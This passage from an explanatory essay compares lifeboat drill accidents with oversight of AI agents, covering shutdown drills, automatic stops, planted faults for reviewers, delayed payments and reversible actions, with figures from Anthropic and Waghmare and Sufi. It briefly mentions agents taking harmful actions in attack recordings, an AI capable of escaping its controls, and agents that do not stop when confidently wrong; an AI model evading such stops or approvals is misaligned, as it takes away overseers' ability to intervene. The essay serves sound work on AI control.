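Drills can also cause harm. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), which investigates accidents on British ships, reviewed ten years of its records in *Review of Lifeboat and Launching Systems' Accidents* (2001). Accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 professional seafarers and injured 87, all during drills or tests. In the same period, MAIB received no report of a merchant ship using its lifeboats in a real evacuation. MAIB put the 12 deaths at 16% of all lives lost on merchant ships, but it also counted 73 deaths from other causes, which makes the share 14%.

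Seven of the deaths involved the hooks that hold the boat. Ships built after July 1986 had to have hooks that could open while still bearing the boat's weight, and manufacturers produced complicated mechanisms that crews often did not understand. If a crew reset a hook wrongly while recovering the boat from a drill, the hook could open without warning at any time before the boat next reached the water, including during the next drill.

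Despite these figures, lifeboat drills may save more lives than they take. At that rate, drills and tests would kill about 60 people in fifty years, and a well-practised crew could save more than that in a single ferry disaster. Ten years without an evacuation is too short a period to settle the question. But MAIB also found that the accidents had damaged confidence in the equipment. Some captains took part in launches to reassure their crews, though they were privately uneasy. When a ferry's engine room caught fire, the captain had the lifeboats made ready but sent people off through a side door into tugs and rescue boats, apparently because he did not fully trust the ship's own boats.

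Captains sensibly held drills in good weather, so nobody knew how well the boats and crews would cope in bad weather.

Regulators later tried to make launching safer. *Minimizing risks of lifeboat drills*, from the marine insurer Skuld, explains that since July 2006 the main treaty on safety at sea has not required a crew to be aboard during the launch, although ships must still launch their boats at least every three months. People can board once the boat is in the water. Accidents continued, and Professional Mariner reports a count of 60 deaths and 145 serious injuries worldwide during lifeboat testing in the ten years to 2017. That total covers far more ships than MAIB's, so we can't tell from comparing the two whether the change helped.

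Recovering lifeboats remains a weak point. CHIRP's *Lifeboat Drills*, from a confidential safety-reporting programme, complains that the treaty barely covers raising the boat again, which is when most accidents have happened. In the fatal drill described in TAIC's *Container vessel "Nicolai Maersk", fatality during lifeboat drill, Auckland, 13 February 2001*, the winch motor kept cutting out as the crew returned a boat to its place. They kept the motor running by closing a switch by hand, which bypassed the limit switches meant to stop it.

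A failed AI shutdown drill is more likely to lose data or interrupt a service than to kill someone, unless the agents run something like a hospital or a power grid. The same precautions still apply. Harmless scripts can stand in for dangerous agents, just as an empty boat can replace a full one in a drill. Preparing for a test can create danger, as it did at Chernobyl, and the restart needs its own safety checks because staff in a hurry to restore service may bypass a safeguard. If a stop mechanism is so complicated that people need extensive training to use it safely, the company should simplify it before running drills.

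### Automatic stops

Companies can also reduce their dependence on both watching and drills.

| Measure | Can it prevent harm within seconds? | Can it deal with a problem nobody foresaw? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Rarely | Sometimes | Attention fades |
| Drills | No | Sometimes, if they are varied | They depend on someone noticing the problem |
| Automatic stops | Yes | Rarely | They miss some problems and interrupt harmless work |
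| Planted faults | No | Rarely | Staff may learn to spot only the planted ones |
| Delayed or reversible actions | Yes, for the actions they cover | Often | Work slows down, and some actions cannot be undone |

An automatic stop replaces the person in all three steps of the model. If it recognises 70% of dangerous situations and works 95% of the time, it stops 67% of them, compared with 43% for the practised team. These numbers are also invented. If the team could deal with 43% of the cases the software missed, the two together would reach 81%. But those cases are probably the hardest to see. If people noticed only one in twenty of them, the team would raise the total only to about 68%.

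Automatic stops can also fail or be attacked. Perez recounts that in 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered the malware only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. Someone still has to test the automatic stop and, after it has triggered, decide whether it is safe to restart.

Agents also sometimes stop themselves. In the Anthropic study, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses help when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but they don't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

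Perez describes a more radical version, proposed by Vincent Conitzer, in which developers would build an AI system whose main goal is to be switched off. A system too weak to achieve this would do the useful work it was given instead, while one capable enough to escape its controls would shut itself down. The idea is clever, but it works only if the developers then stop building stronger systems, and they may be tempted to remove the goal and try again.

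### Planted faults

Planted errors in an agent's work keep reviewers alert and show how many errors they catch, as fake weapons do in airport X-rays. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to missed errors by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest checking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each review while approving just as much. Both methods would give a company a measured value for the first step in the model, which it otherwise has to guess.

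They warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge staff. People who fear for their jobs may then concentrate on finding the planted errors and neglect everything else. Planted faults also test only whether someone notices a problem, unless that person has to act on it. If the responder must judge the fault, order a stop and confirm it, the exercise becomes an unannounced drill. This combination is probably better than either measure alone, because it tests noticing and responding together.

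### Slower and reversible actions

Delaying an agent's actions gives people more time to intervene, even if they react no faster. Suppose a company holds all outgoing payments for an hour, and this raises the chance of carrying out a stop in time from 0.6 to 0.9. If nothing else changes, the overall chance of a timely stop rises from 18% to 27%, slightly more than better monitoring achieved. But the delay is wasted if nobody looks at the payments during that hour, and it would be unacceptable for an agent that trades shares.

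If people can easily undo an action, they don't need to stop it in time. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, they must have the access needed to restore it, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. A backup can bring back a deleted file, but deleting a message after an outsider has read it doesn't meet the third condition.

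Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can use. They provisionally rated 115 of the 203 tools that change something, or 57%, as irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The figures are compatible because Anthropic counted actions agents took, while Waghmare and Sufi counted available tools, many of which agents may seldom use. Both figures are rough. Anthropic used Claude to make its estimates, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tool ratings with an AI assistant's help, only 75 stayed the same. Most of the others moved to a less reversible class.

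At Anthropic's rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. A person could review four actions properly, which is much better than approving 500 from habit. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends this approach, with more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

A cautious system may still ask for approval much more often. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or for more than one in five of the agent's actions. They covered the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action, while a simpler rule based on whether the agent was reading or writing covered 18. But all of that improvement came from treating visited web pages as a possible way for data to leak.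 The test also did not include people, who might have approved the harmful actions anyway.

Undoing an action can create new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring an old copy of a file erased changes someone else had made since. Removing a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. A safer method compared the versions, kept later changes where it could, and left conflicts for a person to resolve.

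*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep a memory between tasks, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo effects outside the system, such as a payment, were even rarer. A company that relies on undoing an agent's changes should therefore rehearse that too. The test file should include an edit that a colleague made after the agent's change, because simply restoring the earlier version would erase the colleague's work.
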